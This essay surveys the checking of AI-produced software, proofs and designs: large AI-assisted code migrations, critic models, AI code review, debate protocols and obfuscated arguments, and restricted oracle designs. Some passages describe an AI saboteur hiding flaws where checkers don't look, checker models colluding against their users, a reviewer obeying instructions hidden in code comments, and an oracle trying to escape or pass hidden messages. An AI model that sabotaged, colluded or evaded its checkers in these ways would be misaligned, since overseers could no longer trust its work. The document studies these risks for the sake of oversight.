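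In another case, Claude had left in a temporary value of 64, which cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Only large projects reached the limit, and reaching it also exposed an error that Claude had copied from the original. Comparing the two versions could not have revealed that error, because both had it.

The reference could also be too strict. One test required Bun to report an error when it read a file with 25,000 levels of nesting. The Rust version failed because it used memory more efficiently and read the file without an error.

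Nineteen faults in 780,000 lines is about one per 41,000 lines, which is impressive if nineteen is close to the true total. After the switch, Bun's developers began testing its parsers around the clock with automatically generated inputs, and 100 billion runs led to about 15 proposed fixes. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files inside the copy of Claude Code on a Mac, which suggests that the new Bun was already running on millions of devices. Users would probably have noticed faults that affect everyday use by then, but rare faults and security holes might have gone unnoticed.

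GitHub made a similar change more gradually, moving the program that runs its Copilot coding agent from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about 14 and a half weeks. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, writes that a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before AI agents. Engineer's Codex (2026), in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, says the AI cost around $120,000 and the work took three weeks of Toub's time. The team replaced one component at a time and shipped 135 releases along the way, so if something broke, they could check the latest component first.

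Automated tests and human reviewers checked the changes. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the changes came in 128 batches, which works out to over 6,000 lines per batch. At 300 lines an hour, Toub could have read fewer than six batches in three weeks. His teammates also reviewed the work, but Jovanović's *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (2026) points out that no human read all of it.

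GitHub's benchmarks show that the new program is at least three times as fast as the old one. Measuring speed is easy, but establishing that no user depended on a detail that has changed is much harder. Engineer's Codex warns that agents miss this kind of hidden behaviour in old systems.

Anthropic had this problem when it rebuilt its Messages API, through which other programs use Claude. Claude wrote a first version of the main part in Rust in about a week, but TechRepublic's *Anthropic Used Claude to Rebuild Its API in Rust* (2026) reports that verification then took months. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) explains that users of live systems often rely on quirks that no test covers, which makes the work easier to generate than to verify. Engineers used the old API as the reference, and teams of Claude agents tracked down the differences.

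So having an original to copy doesn't always make the copy easy to check. Bun's original came with more than a million recorded expectations, but nobody had written down much of what the API's customers relied on.

### Proving a new kernel correct

The best-documented comparison of writing software with checking it predates AI coding. It concerns seL4, a small operating-system kernel, the program that controls what all other programs on a computer may do. Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that designing and writing its 8,700 lines of C took 2.2 work-years. Proving that the code met its specification took about 11 work-years, and they spent another nine on tools and libraries that later projects could reuse. They expected a similar proof to take six work-years the next time.

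Checking the kernel took five times as much work as building it, even without counting the tools. A reviewer could have read the whole kernel in about 29 hours, so this doesn't refute Christiano. But that reviewer would have accepted a kernel with many faults, since the proof found more than 100 bugs that testing had missed.

The parts of the kernel depend heavily on one another, so some changes took a great deal of work to verify. One new feature added less than 5% to the code, but it broke assumptions that many other parts relied on. Klein and colleagues needed about a work-year to verify the kernel again, nearly half the time it had taken to design and write the kernel.

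Daniel Matichuk and colleagues (2015) studied about 15,000 lemmas from seL4 and two other projects. They found that proof length grew with the square of statement length, so a statement twice as long needed a proof about four times as long. The number of pairs of parts grows in the same way, but this doesn't prove that interactions between parts were the cause.

AI has since greatly reduced the work of writing proofs, as the 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem suggest. Verifying a new kernel would therefore not take 11 work-years today, but somebody would still have to check that its specification was right.

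### Faults that appear only after construction

Chip designers can test only a simulation until the chip is manufactured, whereas software testers can run the actual program. Wilson Research Group regularly surveys chip projects for Siemens, which sells verification software. Past surveys found that the average project spent slightly over half its time on verification. Even so, in the 2024 survey only 14% of projects had a first version good enough for production, the lowest share in two decades. The rest had to correct the design and manufacture it again, which takes months and can cost tens of millions of dollars for the most advanced chips. Some companies plan for a second version from the start, so the 14% partly reflects how much risk they are willing to take.

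A design that nobody understands can still be easy to check if measurements cover everything the user needs. In 2024, Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University and collaborators described radio chips whose metal structures an AI had designed. The shapes look random, and Sengupta said people cannot really understand them. The engineers simulated the structures in detail, then made chips and measured them.

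Three complex numbers fully describe how a metal structure with two terminals responds at any one frequency. An engineer can therefore check it at 100 frequencies by measuring 300 such numbers, without knowing why the shape works. But an engineer who doesn't know which features of the shape are important can't predict how wear or small manufacturing errors will affect it, and has to measure those effects too.

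For an airliner, nobody could take all the necessary measurements. Regulators require that a failure that would bring one down happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. If the true rate is *q* per hour, the chance of flying *n* hours without a failure is about

*e*^(−*qn*),

which falls to 5% when *qn* = 3. To show by flying alone that the rate is low enough, manufacturers would need three billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years. Engineers therefore test the components and calculate the rest.

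Those calculations can be badly wrong. Specialists at the US Federal Aviation Administration spent about 200,000 hours, or around 100 work-years, on Boeing's 787 before approving it in 2011, not counting Boeing's own work. Boeing had estimated that the plane's new lithium-ion batteries would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. In January 2013, two failed within ten days, when the whole fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours. If Boeing's estimate had been right, the chance of two such failures by then would have been about 1 in 20,000. Boeing's tests had suggested that a short circuit in one battery cell would not spread to the others, but in service it did. Regulators grounded the fleet for about three months.

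A new reactor design takes even longer to approve. NuScale Power, an American company, spent over $500 million and two million hours of labour on its application for a small reactor. Much of that went to designing and testing the reactor, so these figures overstate the cost of checking alone. The application came to about 12,000 pages, and the regulator's technical review lasted about three and a half years, until August 2020. NuScale then applied for approval of a more powerful version, and that review took less than two years. The regulator could compare it with a design it already knew, which probably explains much of the difference. A model that could design a new reactor in an afternoon would save little of the review time.

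### Experiments on the way to a new machine

The need for physical experiments delays useful designs, but it may also protect people from dangerous ones. *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligance*, an online essay, argues that no AI could design a new kind of self-replicating molecular machine that works the first time. An experienced engineer can often design a circuit board that works the first time, but only because other people have studied every chip on it. Nobody has done this for the parts of such a machine, and simulating a large one from the laws of physics would take far too much computing.

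Good laboratories would therefore have to run experiments, build prototypes and report in detail how each one failed, whoever designed the machine. The essay concludes that people could choose to delay the final step by years and use the time to study and improve the AI. Each experiment also lets someone checking a design compare the model's prediction with the result.

Yudkowsky replied that people who reasoned this way in 2008 told him that even a superintelligence could not work out how proteins fold. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which is nowhere near superintelligent, later predicted the shapes of most proteins. A commenter answered that AlphaFold 2 still makes errors and that small errors add up. If a design depends on 100 predictions, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 37%.

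Another commenter thought a clever designer could avoid this by choosing predictable parts and leaving safety margins. The commenter quoted Eric Drexler, who developed the idea of molecular machines. Drexler notes that nobody calculates the strength of a particular grade of steel from physical law. Engineers look it up or pull a sample until it breaks, then add a margin for what they don't know.

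AlphaFold 2 suggests that a capable AI could learn much more from existing data than people expect. It doesn't show that an AI can do without experiments, because it learned from more than 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had already measured. Still, anyone counting on ten years of experiments as a safeguard might get only one or two years.

Intermediate tests also miss faults that depend on scale. Chemicals reacting in a tank can produce heat in proportion to the tank's volume, but the heat escapes through its surface. A tank ten times as large in every dimension produces 1,000 times as much heat but has only 100 times the surface area, so each square metre has to carry away ten times as much heat. A mixture that stays cool in a laboratory may therefore overheat and explode in a factory tank.

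The first large nuclear reactor had a fault of this kind. In September 1944, the B Reactor at Hanford, in Washington State, shut itself down within about a day of starting up. The reaction was producing xenon-135, which absorbs the neutrons that keep the reaction going. A smaller pilot reactor had produced xenon too, but it ran at such low power that nobody noticed the effect. Engineers at the chemical company DuPont had left room for a third more fuel than the physicists thought necessary, and adding the extra fuel solved the problem.

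The fault had not appeared in the pilot reactor, but a safety margin made up for it, as Drexler would expect. It also helped that the fault stopped the reactor instead of making it run out of control. Testing in stages gives much less protection if the first failure at full scale is a disaster, or if a saboteur has designed a fault that appears only at full scale.

### Work that waits for a check

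If models make new work faster than people can check it, unchecked work should pile up. *AI in Science* (2026), by Codreanu and colleagues, reports a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, they said AI saves them nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as some stages of research become easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing. These figures are the scientists' own estimates. A longer list of ideas also does no harm if scientists can tell which ones are worth testing.

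Reviewers in theoretical computer science have more to check than they used to. STOC, one of the field's leading conferences, received 1,665 submissions for 2027, up from about 800 for each of the two previous editions. If each paper needs three reviews, the organisers would need about 5,000 reviews instead of 2,400. The programme committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

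The committee now limits each author to five submissions and makes them public under the authors' names. Each paper also needs a video of an author explaining it. An author who has to explain a proof in public has a strong reason to check it before submitting, so the rules return some of the work of checking to authors. The video itself doesn't show that the proof is correct.

In biology, even a well-checked finding may leave open the most useful question, which is what the discovered thing does. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, which bacteria use to cut up the DNA of viruses and biologists use to edit genes. According to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), nobody knew in early October what the new system does. Mario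 Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that a team there had already found essentially the same thing and shared its unpublished work with Claude.

People will need laboratory experiments to establish the system's function, whoever found it first. A few weeks is a short wait compared with the history of CRISPR. Japanese researchers first noticed its repeating DNA in 1987, and nobody demonstrated that it protects bacteria from viruses until 2007. But agents could repeat a 21-hour search every day. If each search found one new system and a laboratory needed a year to study it, 365 laboratories would have to work full-time to keep up.

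## Whether AI checkers can close the gap

Much of the work of checking is reading, which models do far faster than people, though experiments take time whoever runs them. A user who has one model check another's work still has to decide whether to believe the checker. Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, argued in his 2023 talk that making this decision is often much easier than checking the work without help.

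### Confirming a bug instead of finding it

Leike's example is a model that writes an entire code base. People are bad at finding subtle bugs, as the amount of buggy software shows. But if a second model identifies the faulty line and an input that triggers the bug, a programmer only has to confirm it.

Leike sorted tasks into levels. People can judge level-one tasks unaided and level-two tasks with help from an assistant trained only on level-one tasks. A level-two assistant could then help them judge level-three tasks. He wanted to use this approach for alignment research. Reaching level two would give people research free of any flaw they could confirm once someone pointed it out, but flaws they couldn't recognise even then would remain.

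Leike also described how the method could fail. Proving that a bug exists may take a complicated test case, which someone then has to check. At higher levels, it becomes hard to know when to trust the assistant.

Leike recommended a randomised trial to measure how much assistants help. Researchers put a flaw in a real answer and count how often people find it with and without the assistant.

### OpenAI's critic experiments

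McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used planted flaws in this way in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into Python code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug. The researchers asked them to choose bugs that an existing AI critic missed at least once in three attempts. The contractors then rated critiques of the code, and OpenAI used the ratings to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that writes critiques.

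Contractors also reviewed code themselves. They typically had five years of Python experience, spent about 50 minutes on each answer, and could run the code. CriticGPT still caught many more of the planted bugs than they did. On errors that ChatGPT had made by itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the human ones 63% of the time.

One of CriticGPT's comments illustrates what Leike had in mind. A function was supposed to open only files inside a folder called "/safedir", but it only checked that the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT flagged that files in a folder with a similar name would also pass. A reader can confirm this in seconds by trying "/safedir-old".

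CriticGPT's critiques also contained more imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than people's did. When contractors edited its critiques, the results covered about as many real problems as the model's critiques alone, with fewer false alarms.

McAleese and colleagues then ran a critic on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". In 24% of the cases where it reported a problem, contractors agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. A second contractor working without critiques gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

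These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem. If those were a quarter of all the answers, the critic would have exposed problems in 6% of the total, the same as the second contractor, but people would have had to reread only a quarter as many answers.

McAleese and colleagues used short pieces of code in their experiments and did not investigate bugs spread across many lines. The planted bugs also differed from those that models make naturally.

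### Code and proof review since 2025

By late 2025, OpenAI was using AI to review all its code changes. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that coding agents quickly produce more code than people can check thoroughly. In a talk on the same work, Trębacz reported that over 80% of developers' reactions to the reviews were positive, and that the AI reviewer did much better when it could see the whole project and not just the changed lines.

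According to ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), programmers at OpenAI changed their code in response to 52.7% of the AI reviewer's comments. OpenAI had tuned the reviewer to avoid false alarms, even if it missed more bugs, because programmers lose trust in a reviewer that is often wrong.

These figures show that the comments are useful, but not how many bugs the reviewer misses. *The Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) reports a test of four review agents in which about 84% of the comments were useful. Together, however, the agents passed only 41.5% of the benchmark's tests, and OpenAI's Codex passed 20.1%. The paper attributes the low pass rates to a mismatch in what the agents look at, not an inability to find real problems, but bugs in places no reviewer looks still reach the user.

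Trębacz also warned that developers may rely on the reviewer too much. Suppose a programmer misses 40% of bugs and an AI reviewer misses 50%. If their misses are independent, together they miss 20%. If the programmer stops looking, 50% of bugs are missed, which is worse than the 40% missed with no AI reviewer.

There is less evidence on AI review of proofs written in ordinary language. Before the 2026 STOC conference deadline, Google let authors check their papers with a Gemini model. Nearly all the authors who answered a survey found the comments helpful, and one group said the model had found a simple error they had missed for months. The survey couldn't measure how many errors both the authors and the model missed. Meta's textbook project gives reason for caution, because it relied mainly on AI checkers and Lean users soon found fatal errors in the results.

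### Debate, and flaws that neither side can find

A critic may be wrong, and the model that wrote the code may have a good answer. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed letting two models argue in front of a human judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example about code. The reviewing model claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The author model traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes a step that uses a software library. The author model cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version of the library, so the judge only has to look up which version it runs.

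In theory, debate can even settle claims about every case, such as the claim that a circuit is correct on all inputs, but the proof of this assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that when people played the debaters, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal flaw that neither side could find. They called this an obfuscated argument.

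For example, suppose a number is the product of two huge primes, and a dishonest debater claims that it is prime. The dishonest debater splits the range up to the number's square root into ten intervals and says that none of them contains a factor. The honest debater knows this is false because a fast test shows that the number is not prime, but the test does not find the factors. To win, the honest debater has to say which interval contains a factor, and a guess is right one time in ten. If the dishonest debater then splits that interval into ten, the chance of guessing right both times is one in 100.

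Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to cause trouble, since a judge could see that the test for primes is much simpler than the search for factors. But they could build similar arguments for every physics question they were studying, and these looked just like honest ones. At each step, the dishonest debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. After many steps, the argument probably includes enough false claims to support the wrong answer, and the debater doesn't know which claims are false.

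Honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step. Whether or not the argument is flawed, one debater says the steps are almost certainly sound, and the other says there must be a flaw somewhere. If one of 10,000 steps is wrong, a judge who checks 100 at random will miss it 99% of the time.

### Asking for probabilities instead of flaws

Brown-Cohen and colleagues tried to solve this by no longer requiring the honest critic to find the flaw. In their method, one model is the prover and the other the estimator:

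1. The prover breaks its claim into a few subclaims.
2. The estimator gives a probability that each subclaim is true.
3. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it says is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until it is simple enough for a person to judge.

The prover earns a reward for correctly identifying errors in the estimator's probabilities, and the estimator loses the same amount. Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither model can tell which. The estimator can give each a 10% chance of being false. The prover can't tell which of these estimates is badly wrong, so it gains very little. An honest prover can tell which subclaims are true, so it can gain reward if the estimator gives them too high a chance of being false.

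Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that honest provers win and dishonest ones gain almost nothing on average, under certain assumptions. The main one is stability, which means that a conclusion must not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its subclaims. If each subclaim has at most a chance *ε* of being wrong, then for some fairly small number *s*,

chance that the conclusion is wrong ≤ *s* × *ε*.

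For example, suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two-thirds of them do. Overturning this majority would take errors in a quarter of the favourable studies, so *s* is 4. Many independent pieces of evidence make an argument stable.

But a proof with *q* steps fails if any step fails, so *s* equals *q*. The theorem's limit on the estimator's work then exceeds the work of reading the whole proof. Designs in which every part has to work have the same problem. The method is therefore more promising for conclusions with several lines of support than for the long chains of reasoning that people most want help with.

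The prover must also be able to answer all its own subclaims correctly. If it can't, or if no stable argument exists, an honest prover may lose, and the user then rejects a good artefact. Protection against dishonest provers depends on the estimator having the same knowledge as the prover, as Irving explained in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), *Prover-Estimator Debate*. A much stronger prover could use arguments that the estimator can't defend against.

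Beth Barnes replied there that the mathematics was impressive but didn't solve her original examples. She had wanted a way to tell honest complicated arguments from dishonest ones, and this method rejects both. Irving agreed that the paper should not greatly change people's views on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) offers a simpler method with a stronger guarantee, but for the same class of stable problems.

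Experiments have not shown that debate works on problems the judge can't understand. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that debate made human judges more accurate, while most weaker AI judges gained little and some got worse. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) points out that most of the positive results come from experiments that hid the relevant text from the judge. Debaters can help such a judge just by quoting the text, whereas someone checking a chip already has the whole design and still can't tell whether it is sound.

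In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small models to play prover and estimator. The models exploited weaknesses in the game instead of becoming more truthful. Guan and Hou think size was not the only reason. But their models had only a billion parameters, and the untrained estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability, so the result is little evidence of how the strongest models would behave.

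### Picking the best of many attempts

An AI checker can also score many attempts so that the user keeps only the best. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, worked out how much this helps when the scores are imperfect. Suppose that scores and true quality both follow bell curves, measured in standard deviations from the average, and that their correlation is *ρ*. Each attempt's quality is then *ρ* times its score, plus a random part unrelated to the score. Picking the highest score does nothing for the random part, which averages zero. So

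expected quality of the chosen attempt = *ρ* × expected highest score among *N* attempts.

With 4,096 attempts, the highest score is about 3.6 on average. A perfect checker would gain all of that, and a checker with *ρ* = 0.5 would gain 1.8. A perfect checker would gain as much as the weaker one from only about 18 attempts. In Reddy and Karmakar's simulation, the weaker checker kept 50.2% of the perfect checker's gain.

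Real checkers don't follow the formula closely. In one test, Reddy and Karmakar trained a simple checker to score short programs by their surface features. As *N* grew, the programs it chose improved until *N* was about 512 and then got worse, although their scores kept rising, because the checker increasingly picked programs whose scores were too high. Running the programs to check them gave better results at every *N* tested.

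AI judges of real code did better than the formula predicts. Their scores had a correlation of only about 0.12 with quality, but when choosing among 32 attempts they achieved 74% of the gain a perfect checker would. The gain depends on how well a checker ranks the attempts near the top, and its overall correlation can be a poor measure of that.

AI checking can fail even when the model being checked isn't trying to deceive. Reddy and Karmakar searched through honest attempts and found some that the AI judge greatly overrated. When they had a model try to mislead the judge, the scores didn't rise.

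### When checkers miss the same flaws

Users might hope to make up for a weak checker by adding another. If two checkers each miss 10% of flaws and their misses are independent, both miss only 1%. In general, if each misses a share *m* and the correlation between their misses is *c*, then

share of flaws that both miss = *m*² + *c* × *m*(1 − *m*).

With *m* = 10% and *c* = 0.5, the two checkers together miss 5.5% of flaws. If they always miss the same flaws, they miss 10%, so the second checker adds nothing.

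Models from different companies make some of the same mistakes. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) asked models from Google and OpenAI about past share prices. Each company's model was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors coincided at over twice the rate expected by chance. At that rate, two checkers that each miss 10% of flaws would together miss over 2%. The overlap could differ for flaws in code. It is probably larger when the same model writes and reviews, as Trębacz says happens at OpenAI.

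Adding more checkers of the same kind doesn't help catch flaws that they all miss. If no current model can detect 3% of flaws, a hundred AI reviewers will still miss that 3%. A test suite or a proof-checking program is more likely to catch these flaws because it works differently.

### Where models check no better than they write

Leike's argument is about people, but AI checkers also need to be good at judging work like their own. Davidson and colleagues studied this with invented facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease. They trained eight models on sentences that stated the facts, and all eight learned to recognise a correct answer before they could supply it. With enough training, most could do both, which closed the gap.

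They found a similar pattern in the strongest models they tested. When they asked GPT 5.4 for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, it was right half the time. It accepted 80% of the correct scores it was shown and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones. Guessing would get half of these yes-or-no questions right, so the advantage of checking over answering is smaller than it looks.

Models can also fail to recognize that an answer is outdated. When Davidson and colleagues trained models on a new answer to replace an old one, the models gave the new answer but accepted both as correct. A checker might similarly approve code written for an outdated version of a library.

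Davidson and colleagues also discuss earlier studies with different results. One found no gap on a set of general-knowledge questions, perhaps because the model already knew those facts well. Another found that on some tasks, models were better at producing answers than at judging them. So a model that writes something well can't necessarily check it, and developers have to measure both skills for each kind of work.

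### Whether the checker would take the user's side

Yudkowsky doubts that people could rely on even highly skilled AI checkers. He argues in point 35 of *AGI Ruin* that playing AIs off against each other stops working once they can predict one another by reasoning about each other's code. Suppose one AI designs molecular machines and another checks the designs. The designer secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, and the checker wants paperclips. The designer could commit to sharing the universe with any checker that approves its design. If the checker can verify the commitment, both do better by cooperating against their users.

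Yudkowsky says human-level minds can't make this kind of commitment, so the argument is about much more capable systems. Copies of a single model might not need a bargain, because they may already have the same aims.

Christiano replied in 2022 that Yudkowsky was paying too much attention to what the AIs would want. He argued that developers can train and search until they find an AI that raises compelling objections to other AIs' proposals, whatever the AI's own incentives. This works if people can recognise a compelling objection, as Leike expects, and if the AI keeps raising them on work that matters more than its training tasks did. Yudkowsky doubts that good behaviour in training would carry over to such work.

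Debate might also discourage the models from cooperating, because whatever reward one gains, the other loses. They then have no reason to cooperate if reward is their only goal. But in Yudkowsky's example their goals are to get more staples and paperclips, and both can do that if the design is approved.

Another approach does without the second model. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops methods in which a single model has to convince a verifier that does much less computing, so the model has no rival to bargain with. A machine-checkable proof also rules out bargaining, because the kernel accepts or rejects it by fixed rules.

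## When checking keeps a predictor useful as a tool

Any practical checker, whether a person, a test suite or another model, will accept some bad designs, code or proofs. How much users can trust what it accepts also depends on how often the model being checked fails.

### The share of accepted artefacts that are bad

How far users can trust an accepted artefact depends on the share *p* of the model's artefacts that are good, the share *c* of good ones that the checker accepts, and its false acceptance rate *f*:

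chance that an accepted artefact is bad = (1 − *p*)*f* / ((1 − *p*)*f* + *pc*).

The table gives three invented cases. In each, the checker accepts 95% of good artefacts.

| Case | *p* | *f* | Accepted artefacts that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine work, honest errors | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.6% |
| Routine work, skilled saboteur | 0.9 | 0.8 | 8.6% |
| Very hard problem, honest errors | 0.01 | 0.05 | 84% |

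For routine work with honest errors, checking cuts the share of bad artefacts from one in ten to about one in 170.

Against the saboteur, the same check only reduces the share of bad artefacts from 10% to 8.6%, because the saboteur puts flaws where the checker tends not to look. A user who had measured *f* on ordinary mistakes would still believe the share was 0.6%. In practice, bad artefacts may include both honest errors and sabotage. If one in ten bad artefacts is sabotaged, *f* averages 12.5% and about 1.4% of accepted artefacts are bad. Nearly two-thirds of those are sabotaged, because the check removes most of the honest errors and little of the sabotage.

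On the very hard problem, the checker is as good as in the first case, but most of what it accepts is bad because 99% of the attempts are bad. Even if it accepted every good artefact, 83% of what it accepted would still be bad. To reduce that share to 1%, the user would need a checker that passes only about one bad artefact in 10,000. Keeping the highest-scoring of many attempts can make things worse, because it favours artefacts that the checker overrates.

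Users can estimate *f* by planting flaws, but they can't measure *p* directly if they can't tell which artefacts are good. The acceptance rate gives some indication of *p*. The checker accepts 86% of artefacts in the first case and 5.9% in the third, barely more than the 5% it would accept if every artefact were bad. The acceptance rate doesn't help users detect the saboteur, because the saboteur's work passes 93.5% of the time.

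### Weighing the benefit against the cost

Let *B* be the benefit of accepting a good artefact, *H* the harm of accepting a bad one, and *V* the cost of obtaining and checking each artefact. If the alternative is to go without, the model is worth using when

*pcB* > (1 − *p*)*fH* + *V*.

Suppose a good artefact is worth $100,000 and each check costs $10,000. With routine work and honest errors, the model is worth using as long as a bad artefact does less than about $15 million of harm. With the saboteur, the limit is about $940,000. On the very hard problem, the user loses money even if bad artefacts do no harm, because finding one good artefact takes about 105 checks, which cost over $1 million.

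The rule suggests four conditions under which a user can rely on checking. The first is that the output has a certificate that can be checked quickly, which makes *V* and *f* small. The second is that failures show early and can be undone, which limits *H*. Because the rule multiplies *f* by *H*, meeting one of these conditions can partly make up for not meeting the other. For example, a company can tolerate a weak check on advertising copy that it can withdraw, and a user with a complete proof has less need for a way to undo mistakes.

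A requirement that nobody can state is harder to compensate for, because the checker then tests for something other than what the user wants, and a bad artefact can pass every test.

The last condition is that the artefact cannot act on its checker before the check is finished. If a program can alter its test results, for instance, a low *f* measured on harmless test cases means little. The Lean and Mathlib communities avoided this danger with the Riemann proof by checking an inert export.

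People can't protect themselves in the same way from an argument in English, because it affects them as they read it. An AI reviewer may also follow an instruction hidden in a comment. One reader of Yudkowsky's 2022 list suggested that uncommented machine code might therefore be safer to receive than English. But users would then lose the clear explanations that make most code practical to review.

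### Oracles with restricted answers

Users can sometimes change a request that doesn't meet these conditions. Much of the early work on this concerns oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that it aims to escape, and that at least one of its possible answers would persuade or trick people into releasing it.

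A low-bandwidth oracle has to choose its answer from a short list that contains nothing dangerous. For example, engineers might list 1,000 steelmaking processes they would be willing to test and ask for the number of the best one. A bad answer would lead to one failed test, while a good one could save hundreds. The oracle can't add a process to the list or argue for its choice.

The users also need a way to score the answer. For a list of research projects, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding the recommended project and one picked at random, then rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice turns out. Users can judge this subjectively, so the method works even for goals that people can recognise but not define.

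But people then have to come up with the options. A choice from 1,000 options gives only about 10 bits of information, far too little to specify a new chip design. Users might combine several short answers into a longer one, but answers that are safe separately can be dangerous together. Armstrong and O'Rourke would allow this only if users can score and reward each answer before asking for the next.

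Their other design, the counterfactual oracle, can give long answers. Its operators hide a few of the answers, chosen at random, from everyone. For these, an automatic system waits to see what happens and rewards the oracle for accuracy. For all the others, the oracle gets nothing, and the operators shut it down before anyone reads the answer. So

reward = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *I* is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise, and *S* scores the prediction *o* against the actual outcome *F*. An answer that tricks its readers earns nothing, because the oracle is only paid when there are no readers. It does best by predicting what will happen if nobody sees its answer.

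Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a prediction changed the profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company on course to make 6 would therefore make 7.8 if the network published a prediction of 6. The network learned to predict profits almost perfectly when its predictions were hidden, but its published predictions stayed wrong. A network rewarded for its published predictions could have predicted 10.5 for that company, and publishing that figure would have made it correct.

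The answers are therefore accurate for a world in which users never read them. That can be what users want. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks hope for predictions they can prove wrong by acting on them. Its version of the oracle hides answers only in the hypothetical world it uses for planning, so users can read every real answer.

The counterfactual oracle also needs questions that an automatic system can score. If users ask whether a medical treatment will work, someone must test the treatment whenever the oracle's answer stays hidden. In 2019, Armstrong offered $1,000 for good questions to ask the two oracles. His announcement, *Contest*, acknowledges that users of either design can't ask whatever they like or hold long discussions to clarify terms.

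One entrant proposed asking the counterfactual oracle to predict the best posts on an AI safety forum over some future period. Readers would get the forum's research early, but only research that its members would have written anyway. Another participant worried that a hostile AI built during that period could write some of the posts, and that a chain of predictions could carry its messages back from decades ahead. The participant later accepted that operators could prevent long chains by suspending their oracles for a while after each hidden answer, but a message could still travel back a single step.

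Both designs give the oracle an incentive to behave well, but training might not produce an oracle that responds to that incentive. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* argues that an oracle that ignores all the effects of its predictions is unlikely to arise by default, and that nobody knows how to train one. The designs also don't prevent unintentional errors.

### Asking for a tool instead of a design

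Yudkowsky challenged his readers to name an act powerful enough to save the world that people could still check. One reader proposed asking the AI only for a program that simulates atoms quickly and accurately. Engineers would then use the simulator to design molecular machines themselves.

The simulator is easier to check than a machine because people already have programs that do the same job slowly. They could compare its results with those of the slower programs on millions of small examples, using an automatic search for cases where the results differ. They could also require proofs that its simulations conserve energy and that its errors stay within stated limits. Its running time would have to be constant too, since an AI could otherwise steer engineers away from certain designs by making them slow to simulate.

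Yudkowsky replied that he had needed to think about the proposal for more than five seconds, which was "already a huge victory". He thought its advantage was that the AI would find it harder to turn its engineering ability into a harmful machine. But he pointed out that the AI would have to be good enough at engineering to write the simulator, yet too weak at strategy to get past people through the simulator's code alone. The proposer agreed that this was a big unproven assumption.

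Comparisons on small examples also can't guarantee accuracy for large machines, because small errors can build up. And users lose the design itself. Another commenter noted that the approach works only for problems that people would have solved eventually, and that a good tool could speed up dangerous research as much as safety research.

### Asking for a design with a proof

A user who wants the design itself could also ask for a proof of its safety properties, as Tegmark and Omohundro recommend in *Provably safe systems*. But the AI could still choose any design that provably meets the requirement, including one with a backdoor that the requirement doesn't exclude.

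*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* describes a way to remove that freedom. Users ask for the shortest design that meets the requirement and, if several are equally short, the one that comes first alphabetically. Only one design fits, so the AI can't substitute another. The users extract it through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a valid design of a given length begins with 0. The AI can prove a yes with an example, but proving a no means ruling out every possible design, which the AI does by answering a series of partly random challenges from a simple program. The users see only that program's verdict.

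This takes about eight million questions for a one-megabyte design. Users would also get the shortest design, which might be slow or impossible to maintain unless they had written speed and clarity into the requirement. The post says the main obstacle is that the questions people want answered lack mathematical definitions. Checking also can't force a model to supply good work, so an AI could steer people by withholding some answers, and the post warns that this might be fatal to the approach.

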